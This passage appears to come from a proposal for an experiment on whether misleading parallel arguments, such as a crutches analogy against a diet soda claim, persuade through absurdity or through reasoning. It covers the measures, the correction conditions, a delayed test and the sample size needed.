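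Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how well the diet soda argument supports its conclusion. If the crutches parallel lowers the rating by 20 points and the car example lowers it by 18, absurdity probably explains nearly all of the effect. If the car example lowers it by only 2 points, people are mostly responding to the reasoning. Researchers should also ask people separately whether the conclusion is true. Someone who understands the crutches parallel will rate the argument much lower but will be only slightly less confident in its conclusion, since diet soda might cause weight gain anyway.

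The experiment should also vary the tone, because a polite parallel may work differently from a mocking one. Some readers of the misleading parallels should also see a reply that points out the difference between the two arguments, as the honest side in a debate would. If the reply restores their trust in the bridge, debate can handle unfair parallels. Otherwise, the rules would have to ban them.

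Researchers can reuse several measurements from existing work. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* compares messages that restate an opponent's position faithfully, misrepresent it or don't restate it at all, and measures how trustworthy, reasonable and persuasive they seem. A misleading parallel also misrepresents an opponent, so researchers could ask the same questions about it. *Correction approaches and hashtag framing in addressing Mpox misinformation on Instagram* (2025) describes an experiment that measured misperceptions immediately and a day later. A study of parallel arguments could also include a test a day later, asking people to find the same fault in an argument about a new subject. People who remember only that the example about crutches was funny would probably fail this test.

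Such an experiment would need more people than most of those above. It mainly compares four groups, made up of people who see the diet soda argument with or without the crutches and people who see the bridge argument with or without the car. Suppose that ratings vary by about 25 points from person to person, and that the fair parallel lowers them by 10 points more than the misleading one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 in all. They would also need many pairs of arguments, because a result from two targets might reflect only what people think about soda and bridges.
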